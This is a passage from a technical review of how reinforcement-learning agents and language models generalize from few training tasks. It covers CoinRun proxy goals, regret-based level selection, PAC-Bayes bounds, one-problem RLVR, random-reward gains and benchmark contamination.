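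Moving the coin in only 2 per cent of levels may have worked in CoinRun because the agent still saw many such episodes. At roughly 100 steps per episode, 200 million steps amount to about two million episodes, of which about 40,000 would have had a moved coin. An agent that seeks the coin also loses no reward on the other levels, where the coin is at the end anyway, so those levels do not push it back towards the proxy. This explanation is inferred from the set-up, and the researchers did not test it.

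The percentage may also be a poor guide for smaller training sets. Two per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000, but 2 per cent of 500 is 10. An agent could memorize ten levels as exceptions, fetching the coin in those and running right everywhere else. Agents trained on only 100 ordinary CoinRun levels learned little that carried over to new ones, so ten levels seem unlikely to teach a general rule about coins. This too is an inference, since none of these experiments varied the size of the training set and the share of separating levels together.

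A large number of separating levels is also not always enough. The settings that Abdel Sadek and colleagues report imply that each ordinary run in the corner game drew about 1.5 million levels. At p = 1 per cent, some 15,000 of these would have come from the generator that put the cheese anywhere in the maze, yet the agents still went to the corner. It seems safest to assume that an agent needs enough separating levels to prevent memorizing, and that these must be a large enough share of all its training levels that following the proxy significantly reduces its reward.

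### Training on the levels that go worst

If rare levels teach too slowly, a training method could find them and present them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to do this by means of regret:

regret on a level = best return any policy could get there − return the agent gets there

A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a great deal when the cheese is somewhere else. In minimax regret training, a second program, called the adversary, chooses the mix of levels on which the agent's average regret is highest, and the agent trains to reduce it. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary will keep choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner. This raises p in the formula above until following the proxy leads to high regret.

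The second theorem concerns an ideal version of this method. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return after training is within ε of the best possible, however common separating levels have become. This is because a policy that plays every level perfectly has no regret on any of them, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero and the trained policy's is at most ε. The adversary could have chosen the mix of levels that the policy meets after training, so the policy's regret on that mix is also at most ε. The argument assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its level. If it cannot, there may be no policy that plays every level perfectly, and the guarantee weakens.

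The adversary has to look for levels with high regret, not just low reward. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had it look for low reward, about 80 per cent of the levels it collected in the corner game were mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. No policy can earn anything in such a maze, so the agents had nothing to learn there, and they did badly even on ordinary levels. Searching for high regret avoids these mazes because their regret is zero.

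The researchers tested two existing methods. One stores levels with high estimated regret and replays them. The other also creates new levels by making small random changes to stored ones, such as adding a wall. Both require the best possible return on each level. In one set of runs, a program computed it exactly. In the other, the methods used the highest return that any attempt on that level had achieved.

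In the corner game, every version of regret-based training taught agents to go to the cheese at p = 1 per cent, where ordinary training failed, and some versions worked at lower shares. The editing method with exact regret did well in all three games at every non-zero share, down to 0.001 per cent. Estimated regret was less reliable, and in Keys and Chests the editing method did worse with it than ordinary training did. High scores on levels with few chests rarely happen by chance, so the best recorded score was probably far below the maximum, which made the agent's regret look small. The best possible result is also impossible to compute exactly for most language-model tasks. The exception is when a checker gives a reward of 1 for success and the task is known to be solvable.

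### What the designer has to know in advance

Designers would only think to put 2 per cent of coins in random places if they suspected that the agent would learn to run right. In CoinRun that risk is easy to see in hindsight. It would have been harder to predict that some agents would find a yellow line by its red component and others by its green one, or that episode length would determine whether an agent valued shields. Shah and colleagues say that anticipating all the relevant kinds of variety is a core difficulty, and that researchers often miss some even in image classification.

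Minimax regret training only relaxes this requirement. The designer does not have to name the proxy or identify the separating levels, but the generator or the editing step must be able to produce them. With p at zero, the adversary had no separating levels to replay. The editing method could still prevent the wrong goal, but only when the researchers let it move the cheese or change the balance of keys and chests. A designer therefore has to decide that the cheese's position should vary, which is close to guessing the proxy. Minimax regret training also needs a correct reward on the separating levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases.

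A language model may be able to suggest how training could teach the wrong goal. Nait El Barj and Sautory gave GPT-4 a description of the maze game with examples of the agent's play, and asked how the training might fail. In 80 per cent of queries, it pointed out that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart. It also listed other possible flaws, which the researchers set aside, so a designer would still have to decide which suggestions to act on. The 80 per cent may overstate how well the method works, because the maze is a simple case and Langosco and colleagues had already described this flaw in 2022.

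Armstrong and colleagues tried a method that does not require anyone to predict the proxy goal before training. Their agent explored 50 levels in which the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward. A proprietary algorithm then compared these levels with the training levels and produced two candidate goals, reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected 71.7 per cent of moved coins, up from 59.1 per cent. When it pursued the average of the two goals, with no human choice, it collected 65.4 per cent. The method still needs levels in which the coin has moved.

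## Why a pretrained model may need fewer training tasks

A CoinRun agent has to discover from reward alone that pits kill it and that jumping clears them. A language model starts reinforcement learning with many general procedures learned from its pretraining text, such as setting up an equation or running a program's tests before changing the code, but it doesn't use them reliably.

A pretrained model might get a maths question right in one attempt out of four, usually when it writes out the algebra. Each correct attempt makes writing out the algebra more likely. That procedure also earns reward on other questions, whereas a memorized answer earns reward on only one. Once nearly all attempts succeed, the advantages in GRPO fall to zero and the model largely stops changing. By then it has learned to solve its training questions through a small change in behaviour, with little chance to memorize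 individual answers. A network with random weights has to learn such a procedure from scratch, while shortcuts that work on only one level earn the same reward.

If this account is right, the number of problems a model needs should depend on what it learned before reinforcement learning began.

### Changing what the model knows beforehand

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model's pretraining text contained, so Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated all the text themselves in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained small models, with 100 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems. Each problem was a chain of operations in a setting such as a zoo or a school. Problems in one setting had 2 to 20 operations. Problems in a second setting had only two, and the researchers varied how many of these the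 text contained. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems, half from each setting, with up to 20 operations.

The models failed to learn to solve problems in the second setting when it made up none or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text, even though half of their reinforcement learning took place in that setting. They succeeded when it made up 1 per cent, even on chains of 20 operations. Reinforcement learning evidently built on the two-operation examples. The 1 per cent threshold comes from tiny models and one kind of arithmetic, so it may not apply to commercial models.

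In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on chains of 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then raised its single-attempt accuracy on such problems, but not its pass@128, the share of problems it solves at least once in 128 attempts. So on familiar problems, reinforcement learning only made the model more consistent at what it could already do. Pass@128 rose on longer chains, most dependably when reinforcement learning used problems slightly harder than those in pretraining.

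The closest counterpart to the CoinRun experiment on training levels is *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* by Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026). They trained Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on sets of 8 to 2,048 problems. Each model received only problems that it had solved in at least one but not all of 16 attempts. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, from training on eight maths problems until the training reward levelled off.

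| Model | Updates until training reward levelled off | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AMC (competition maths) | Gain on SCP-Hard (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 18.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 12.7 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 3.9 |

The Qwen models had far more pretraining text than the Llama models. When Qwen models trained on maths or science problems, the number of problems made almost no difference to test scores in the same field, while the Llama models needed 512 or more. The number of problems did matter for Qwen models when they trained on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text.

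Repetition cannot explain the difference. Each update used 64 questions, so each of the eight problems came up about 2,400 times before the first Qwen model's reward levelled off, with several attempts each time. A CoinRun agent trained on 500 levels plays each one roughly 5,000 times, which is in the same range. The Llama model repeated its problems far less but memorized sooner. It soon earned full reward on its training problems, but a second language model judged that the reasoning behind many of its correct answers did not support them.

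Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides their pretraining, so Rahman and colleagues also changed the starting point of a single Llama model. They pretrained it further on 52 billion tokens of mathematics, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 maths problems with the reasoning written out. After both steps, it learned well from eight problems. Without the extra pretraining, it gained modestly. With the extra pretraining but no reasoning in the fine-tuning examples, it did not generalize from eight problems. So more mathematical text helped only when the model had also learned to write out its reasoning.

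### A bound on the generalization gap

PAC-Bayes bounds, which go back to work by David McAllester in 1999, make precise the idea that a small change leaves little room to memorize. For returns between 0 and 1, the version in *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* (2024) amounts to

gap ≤ √( (KL(Q, P) + ln(n / d)) / (2(n − 1)) )

- n is the number of training problems, drawn independently from the same generator.
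- P, the prior, is a probability distribution over possible policies. The researcher has to choose it without looking at the training problems.
- Q is the distribution over policies that training produces. It may depend on the problems in any way.
- KL(Q, P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over policies h drawn from Q. It is zero if training changes nothing, and large if training ends at policies that were very unlikely under P.
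- d is the probability that the bound fails because of an unlucky draw of problems.

Like the limit that Garcin and colleagues applied to Procgen agents, the formula divides a measure of information by the number of training tasks. The information is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives the simple case of choosing one of M models that the researcher listed in advance, which takes at most ln M nats. Choosing among a thousand models therefore takes at most 6.9 nats, and 50 nats would be enough to choose among about 5 × 10²¹.

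The following example is illustrative. It sets d to 0.05 and assumes two sizes of change, 5,000 nats and 50 nats.

| Change from the prior | Largest gap with 500 problems | Largest gap with 10,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 nats | 2.24 | 0.50 |
| 50 nats | 0.24 | 0.06 |

Returns lie between 0 and 1, so a limit of 2.24 is useless. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, a researcher would need about 250,000 problems for the large change and about 3,000 for the small one.

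*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that the natural prior for a language model is a distribution centred on the pretrained model. The KL term then measures how far training has moved the model from its pretrained behaviour. *Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2023) argues that this distance is shorter than the distance from a random start, because pretraining has already made policies that mishandle language unlikely. RLVR's own KL penalty is related, but it compares two models' answers to a prompt, whereas the bound compares distributions over whole models.

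### What the change costs in practice

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured the change for a real model, Qwen3.5-4B, in maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries. An exact setting of continuous weights can be infinitely far from a smooth prior, as *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) points out, so Zhu and colleagues compressed the change. They trained one copy of the model by ordinary RLVR, then trained a second copy, with only 3,984 adjustable numbers, to imitate the first, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. The second copy kept 84 to 97 per cent of the first copy's accuracy.

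The prior gives shorter descriptions more probability, so the penalty for a change is roughly the length of its description. These lengths ranged from 3,426 to 7,987 bits, or about 2,400 to 5,500 nats. With 440,000 to 2.5 million problems per subject, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the copy's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's.

The measured changes are much closer to the example's 5,000 nats than to its 50. With 500 problems, even the smallest change would give a limit of about 1.5, which guarantees nothing. The bound therefore cannot explain how a model generalizes from a few hundred problems, let alone from eight. But it is only an upper limit, and a better compression method might give a shorter description of the same change.

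The two training stages ran for 200 updates each, with 64 problems per update, so they used at most 25,600 problems, less than 6 per cent of the smallest collection. The rest served mainly to certify the result, so the experiment also does not show that the models needed hundreds of thousands of problems to learn.

### Where the argument stops

The bound fails if the prior depends on the training problems, which happens when the pretraining text contained them. Suppose a model memorized 500 problems and their answers during pretraining. It could score 95 per cent on them without any reinforcement learning, so the KL term would be zero and the bound would limit the gap to 0.10. But the model might score only 60 per cent on new problems, a gap of 0.35. Zhang and colleagues ruled this out by generating separate problems for each stage of training. Zhu and colleagues took their maths problems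 from a 2024 public collection and trained a model from 2026, so its pretraining text could have included some of them.

The bound also covers only new problems from the same generator. For other kinds of problems, Zhu and colleagues prove a different bound, which requires a sample of those problems and a checker for the answers, so using it amounts to testing the model on them. In one such test, the model they had trained on database queries had a guaranteed maths score 4 points below the untrained model's accuracy.

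Finally, the bound covers reward, not the goal the agent pursues. A strong prior speeds up learning of whatever behaviour it favours, whether or not that behaviour is intended. If pretraining happened to favour running right in CoinRun, the agent would need only a small change to do it well, and a few levels might be enough to make it reliably run right instead of seeking the coin.

### Game agents with pretrained parts

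The direct test would train two groups of agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of a game such as CoinRun. One group would start from random weights and the other would have a pretrained visual encoder or language model. The test would then compare how many levels each group needed to play unseen ones well. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published. Researchers have mostly measured how fast agents with pretrained parts learn, or how well they cope with unfamiliar tasks.

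The closest experiment is by Paischer, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning*. They gave game agents a frozen language model with 257 million parameters as a memory. A fixed random projection turned each game image into a blend of the model's word vectors. The agents were tested on six Procgen games in a mode that requires memory. After 25 million steps, they did significantly better than agents with an LSTM in four of the six games. But the agents trained on the full range of levels, so the experiment could not show whether pretraining reduces the number of levels needed.

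Other attempts give mixed results:

- *Pretraining the Vision Transformer using self-supervised methods* (2022) reports that an image network pretrained on some Atari games gave no overall advantage on others, which it attributes to a lack of variety in the pretraining images.
- In *Kinetix* (2024), an agent that had practised on generated physics tasks for 5 billion steps then trained on unfamiliar ones. It mostly learned these faster than an agent starting from scratch, including some that it could not solve at first, but on one it learned more slowly.
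- A pretrained language model clearly beat a randomly initialized one at learning from recorded play in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Even the random version could beat an established smaller model, however, so some of the gain came from the network's size and design.

Without further training, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several robot-control models also showed significant limitations on Procgen tasks (Guruprasad, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking Vision, Language, & Action Models in Procedurally Generated, Open-Ended Action Environments*). *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) argues that game agents still lack a prior that would make pretraining useful across arbitrary environments, because existing work pretrains on hand-picked families of tasks.

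The benefit is much clearer when the game is in text. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) used PPO to train Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters, to find, carry and unlock things in randomly generated rooms described in words. The pretrained model succeeded in 80 per cent of episodes after 250,000 steps, while a version that kept only the pretrained word embeddings was still below 20 per cent after 1.5 million. Adding useless commands such as "sleep" slowed the agents without pretraining but not the pretrained model.

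Pretraining did not stop the model from overfitting to the wording used in training. Unfamiliar nouns did not hurt its performance, but when Carta and colleagues replaced the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", its success rate fell by 87 per cent. When they translated a simple navigation task into French, it succeeded 2 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for random play, even though its pretraining text had included several languages.

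*Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (2022) separates familiar tasks from new ones more cleanly, though its agents learned by imitating 20,000 recorded solutions to household tasks rather than from reward. On tasks like those in training, agents without pretraining scored slightly higher than pretrained agents, 90.8 per cent against 87.6. On goals that combined familiar objects in new ways, the pretrained agents scored 58.2 per cent and the others 47.0. Replacing every word with a random other word barely changed the pretrained agents' final score on the new goals. At least in this experiment, much of the benefit of pretraining did not depend on the meaning of the words.

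## What reinforcement learning on a single problem shows

### One problem, 1.4 million attempts

If eight problems can be enough, one might be too. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is a small Alibaba model pretrained with an emphasis on mathematics but not yet fine-tuned to answer questions. In the first problem they used, the pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area times the cube of the wind speed. A wind of 8 miles per hour puts 4 pounds of pressure on 2 square feet, and the model has to find the speed that puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet.

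4 = k × 2 × 8³, so k = 1/256

32 = (1/256) × 4 × V³, so V³ = 2,048 and V ≈ 12.7

The model could already do nearly all of this. In 128 attempts before training, it answered 12.7 in 58 per cent and 12.8 in 6 per cent. The answer key has 12.8, which is slightly wrong, so few of these attempts earned a reward.

Each update used 1,024 new attempts at the problem, and within 100 updates nearly all of them matched the answer key. The model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 questions, rose from 36.0 to 72.8 per cent. Training on a single geometry problem instead raised it to 73.6 per cent, the same score as training on a set of 1,209 problems that included both. Wang and colleagues tried 14 problems one at a time, and training on 12 of them raised the score by at least 28 points. Training on a problem with a wrong answer key raised it by 18 points, and training on one that was too hard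 raised it by 9.

The model's scores on new questions kept rising long after it had solved its training problem. When it trained on the geometry problem, its average over six maths benchmarks rose by another 9.9 points between updates 500 and 2,000. On the sail problem, overfitting began only after about 1,400 updates, or some 1.4 million attempts. By update 1,860, the model's answers to that problem contained the correct calculation surrounded by gibberish in several languages, but it still wrote normal solutions to other questions and scored 74.0 per cent on MATH-500.

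CoinRun agents that played each of 100 levels about 25,000 times solved only 67 per cent of new levels. The language model attempted its one problem more than 50 times as often, but most of its skill came from pretraining, so it could memorize that problem without losing the skill it used on others.

Once nearly every attempt succeeds, the reward provides almost no learning signal, so something else must explain the later gains. Wang and colleagues also trained with an entropy bonus, which favours less predictable output. Without it, scores improved little after update 150. They conjecture that the bonus pushes the model to try different ways of reasoning, while the reward on the solved problem keeps that reasoning correct.

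### How much of the gain was format

Only 60 per cent of the base model's MATH-500 solutions put the final answer in the box that the scoring program looks for, and about 40 per cent ended with repeated text. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how much the score would rise without teaching the model any mathematics. The table gives the percentage of questions solved.

| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
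|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Sail problem with a solution placed in the prompt, no training | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| Entropy bonus alone, no reward, 20 updates | 63.4 | 25.0 |
| Sail problem, reward for any boxed answer | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Sail problem, reward for the correct answer | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| Geometry problem, reward for the correct answer | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| 1,209 problems, reward for the correct answer | 73.6 | 35.9 |
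| Alibaba's own fine-tuned version, no further training | 73.4 | 35.6 |

Rewarding the model for boxing any answer, right or wrong, produced 29 of the 37 points it gained on MATH-500 and two thirds of its average gain. The entropy bonus alone gained 27 points, though the output soon became random and the score fell to zero. A second language model, which ignored the boxes, found the right answer in 35.8 per cent of solutions before training and 74.6 per cent afterwards, so the gains came from more than putting correct answers in boxes. A model that gets stuck repeating itself may never reach an answer, and learning to finish properly would fix that.

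The last row is perhaps the most disappointing. Training the raw model on one problem brought it to about the level Alibaba's fine-tuned version had already reached. Training the fine-tuned version on one problem raised its average by 1.5 points, and training it on 1,209 problems raised it by 2.6.

The number of problems mattered more for a model that had learned from a stronger model's long worked solutions. Its average was 37.4 per cent before training, 44.3 after training on one problem, 47.9 after 16 and 49.1 after 1,209.

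Wang and colleagues also chose the sail problem with the help of an earlier training run on all 1,209 problems. They reported each model's scores from the point in training where it did best on the test benchmarks, which favours every trained model in the comparison. This makes the exact scores less reliable but doesn't undermine the finding that many problems work.

### A problem designed to cover several sciences

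In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a specially written problem could do better than an ordinary one. They had strong language models write questions that combine biology, chemistry and physics, then picked the one that drew on the widest range of mathematical skills. The chosen question describes a piece of DNA with 11 base pairs and asks how many photons of violet light would break all the hydrogen bonds between its strands. Eight of the pairs have three bonds each and the other three have two, for a total of 30. At 20 kilojoules per mole each, breaking them all takes 600 kilojoules per mole of DNA.

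The answer in the key is two photons, but two photons supply only about 599 kilojoules per mole, so strictly the answer is three. As with the sail problem, the training still worked with a slightly wrong key.

Li, Huang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and tested it on mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and other subjects. Its average score was 6.4 per cent without training, 19.5 after training on the MATH collection, 25.0 after training on a selected subset of 1,389 problems, and 29.2 after training on one ordinary prealgebra problem. They report that training on the designed problem led to higher scores than training on the ordinary ones.

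The prealgebra problem also helped without any training. With the problem in the prompt as an example, the model's biology score rose from 5.1 to 40.3 per cent. The example contains no biology, so the model must already have had much of that knowledge and failed to use it. The designed problem had little effect as an example in the prompt, with an average score of 7.7 per cent, so any advantage it has comes from training.

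### Questions the model had already seen

MATH-500 has another weakness as a test of Qwen models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave two models the first 60 per cent of each question and asked them to continue it. The table gives the percentage of questions each model completed word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
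| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Qwen model could complete older questions from AMC and AIME, two American school mathematics competitions, but not those from 2025, which strongly suggests that the older ones were in its pretraining text. It also correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the truncated MATH-500 questions. A second audit, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), found the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-14B-Base.

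Some of the gain from one-problem training could therefore come from recalling stored answers. After training on the sail problem, the small Qwen model's score on AIME 2025 rose only from 4.6 to 7.1 per cent, a gain of less than one question out of 30. But on Minerva Math, which Qwen could hardly complete, its score rose from 8.1 to 29.8 per cent. Memorized answers are unlikely to explain that rise. Better formatting explains a good part of it, since training with a reward for boxing any answer raised the score to 22.1 per cent.

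### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded each attempt at random, with a 50% chance, instead of checking its answer. After 300 updates, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards and 26.0 for training on one problem. Llama and OLMo models usually gained nothing from random rewards. Shao and colleagues also repeated the one-problem training on ten models, and it often brought no gain outside the Qwen family. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, adding an irrelevant passage to the prompt raised the Qwen model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training.

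A random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, so it can only change how often the model does what it already does. Shao and colleagues identified one such behaviour in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which often works through a problem by writing Python code that it cannot run. Solutions with code were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for those without it. Training with random and other uninformative rewards raised the share of solutions with code from 65 to over 90 per cent.

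They trace this to the limit on update size that GRPO shares with PPO. Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down. But once the probability has fallen by more than 20 per cent, the limit blocks further pushes down, and once it has risen by more than 20 per cent, the limit blocks further pushes up. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85, which cannot rise by 20 per cent because that would take it to 1.02. For this token, the limit only ever blocks pushes down. Over many updates, this makes the choices that the model already strongly prefers still more likely.

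Researchers disagree about whether this is the main cause. Wu and colleagues blame contamination, because when they trained Qwen on randomly generated arithmetic that it could not have seen before, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that the effect of the limit is too small to guide learning, and also found gains from random rewards in Llama models. They argue that a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

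In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested that argument on two versions of an OLMo model, one saved at the end of pretraining and the other shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun adding more task-focused text. Both versions trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so any difference in their gains must come from the models. With one set of answers, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9.

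They then replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised the model's accuracy from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. When the whole prompt was random, no run got above 23 per cent. In the best case, the instruction was enough to improve the model without any real training problems. Most runs gained much less, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the debate, describes the cause of these gains as an open question.

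Models with the same score before training can improve by very different amounts. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo versions that both solved 3.5 per cent of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best runs reached 8.5 per cent for one and 55 per cent for the other.

### What changes in the model's answers

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the changes that produce the gain. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on about 17,000 maths problems, so their results come from ordinary RLVR rather than training on a single problem. The model's pass@1 on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 rose from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent.

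They then let the untrained model write the solutions, but compared the two models' most likely tokens at every position. When these differed, they used the trained model's choice; otherwise, the untrained model chose the next token as usual. The trained model supplied only about 4 per cent of the tokens, but accuracy reached 18.4 per cent, which represents 90.5 per cent of the gain, with a margin of error from 77 to 109 per cent.

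| How the solution was written | pass@1 on AIME, per cent |
|---|---|
| Untrained model alone | 10.0 |
| Untrained model, forced to start with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| As above, plus its own top choice wherever the models differ | 14.7 |
| Untrained model, with the trained model's choice wherever they differ | 18.4 |
| Trained model alone | 19.3 |

Forcing the untrained model's first word to be "Alright" recovered 35 per cent of the gain from training. The trained model usually opens with "Alright, I have this problem", while the untrained model often starts calculating at once. Each token becomes part of the text the model continues, so one early choice can change the whole solution. Solutions written with the trained model's help were almost twice as long as those the untrained model wrote alone.

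The other changes are harder to imitate. Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined successful solutions to problems that the untrained model had failed in all 16 attempts. Three quarters of the substitutions were ordinary changes of wording, and few were words of reflection such as "Wait". When they forced the untrained model to write "Wait" at fixed points, its accuracy fell to 4.5 per cent. The trained model seems to have learned when writing "Wait" helps, which a simple rule cannot reproduce.

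The untrained model catches up when given enough attempts. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 61.6 per cent of the problems at least once, and the trained model solved 61.4 per cent. This fits Zhang, Neubig and Yue's finding that training on familiar problems mainly makes a model more consistent. However, this measure also counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 per cent of the time. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also caution that a limited number of attempts cannot reveal every solution a model can produce.

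Evidence from the models' internals is mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features linked to reasoning that were near zero early in training and clearly active by the end, and treats them as newly built. But the model may have had them all along and rarely used them. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs the model prefers but not how it represents errors in arithmetic.

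### Can reinforcement learning teach something new?

The best evidence that it can comes from puzzles that could not have been in any model's pretraining data. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, an old browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the game and generated new puzzles. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only tapes that contain a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these in 128 attempts at each. Over 100 test puzzles, that would be 12,800 failures, so its chance of success per attempt was probably less than 1 in 4,000.

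Ordinary training with a pass-or-fail reward failed because no attempt ever succeeded. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded the model for the share of test cases that a program passed, and then switched to pass-or-fail. For about 450 updates, or some 350,000 attempts, the model still solved less than 1 per cent of the puzzles. Its success rate then climbed suddenly, and the model, which had trained on 742 puzzles, ended up solving all the test puzzles.

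A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so no experiment can prove that an ability was absent before training. But raising a success rate from below 1 in 4,000 to near certainty goes well beyond making a model more consistent, and counts as teaching in any practical sense. The training also had limits. In a separate set of programming tasks about simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar elements, but did poorly when a task needed a different kind of solution.

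Others argue that long training on broad data has the same effect. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project in which prolonged training improved a model on letter puzzles it had previously done badly on. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also cites evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve. These results are more relevant to how companies train their models, but, as Sun and colleagues point out, a large mixed training set makes it hard to tell why the model improved.

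The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they trained models under different conditions. The experiments suggesting that RLVR brings out existing abilities without teaching new ones mostly used modest amounts of training on school and competition mathematics, which was plentiful in the models' earlier training data. Shao and colleagues, who propose this hypothesis, limit it to the amounts of computing that open-source projects use. The Manufactoria experiment used hundreds of different puzzles from an unfamiliar task and gave partial credit.

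One-problem training therefore shows that very few problems can bring out an ability the model already has from pretraining, but not that a few problems are enough to teach a new one. Rahman and colleagues' results on graph puzzles suggest that unfamiliar tasks need more problems. A more direct test would be to repeat the Manufactoria training with 1, 10 and 100 puzzles and check whether the sudden jump still occurs and whether the improvement carries over to puzzles the model has not practised.

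## More problems or more kinds of problem

Sun and colleagues' 742 Manufactoria training puzzles all followed the same rules, so adding a hundred more would have been like adding a hundred CoinRun levels. A developer could instead spend the same money on a generator for a different kind of puzzle. The CoinRun and Procgen experiments do not show which would help a language model more, because they varied only the number of levels within a game.

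### What corresponds to a game level

In Procgen, a new seed produces a different level of the same game, with the same controls and the same way to earn reward. The closest counterpart for a language model is a new problem from the same generator, with the same instructions and checker, such as another list of numbers to sort. A generator that asks for multiplication instead of sorting corresponds to a new game.

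*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) draws a stricter distinction, between tasks and environments. It defines an environment as a set of executable rules that fix the available actions, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. A task adds a goal, constraints, a starting situation and a test of success, but leaves the rules alone. A CoinRun level is a task by this definition, because it differs from other levels only in its starting situation. Sorting and multiplication may also be two tasks in one environment, since both present a text, accept a written answer and return a score.

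The line between more problems and more kinds of problem depends partly on how generators are counted, since a program that first picks sorting or multiplication at random and then writes a problem is itself a single generator. How much two problems have in common matters more for learning, especially whether a procedure that solves one also solves the other. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *SCALER* that longer lists or larger graphs do not add variety in this sense. Problems from one generator share a limited set of templates and typical mistakes, so learning can stall once the model has learned to handle them. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) adds that the usual measures of variety, such as how similar the task descriptions are, may not show which abilities a model acquires.

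Some generators fall between the two cases. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) describes one that creates a new planning world for each problem, including the possible actions and their effects. Another generates the rules of a new two-player game, and the task is to find the best move. Each problem from these generators is closer to a new game than to a new level.

### From one environment to 256

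Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, tested directly whether the number of environments matters. They define an environment as an input template, a problem generator and a verifier. In their sorting environment, the template asks for a list in ascending order and the generator fills in random numbers. The verifier compares the answer with a list that a program has sorted. If x of the N positions are right, the reward is

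(x / N)^10

so a ten-number answer with eight positions right earns only 0.11. An answer of the wrong length earns −0.5, and one that the verifier cannot read earns −1.

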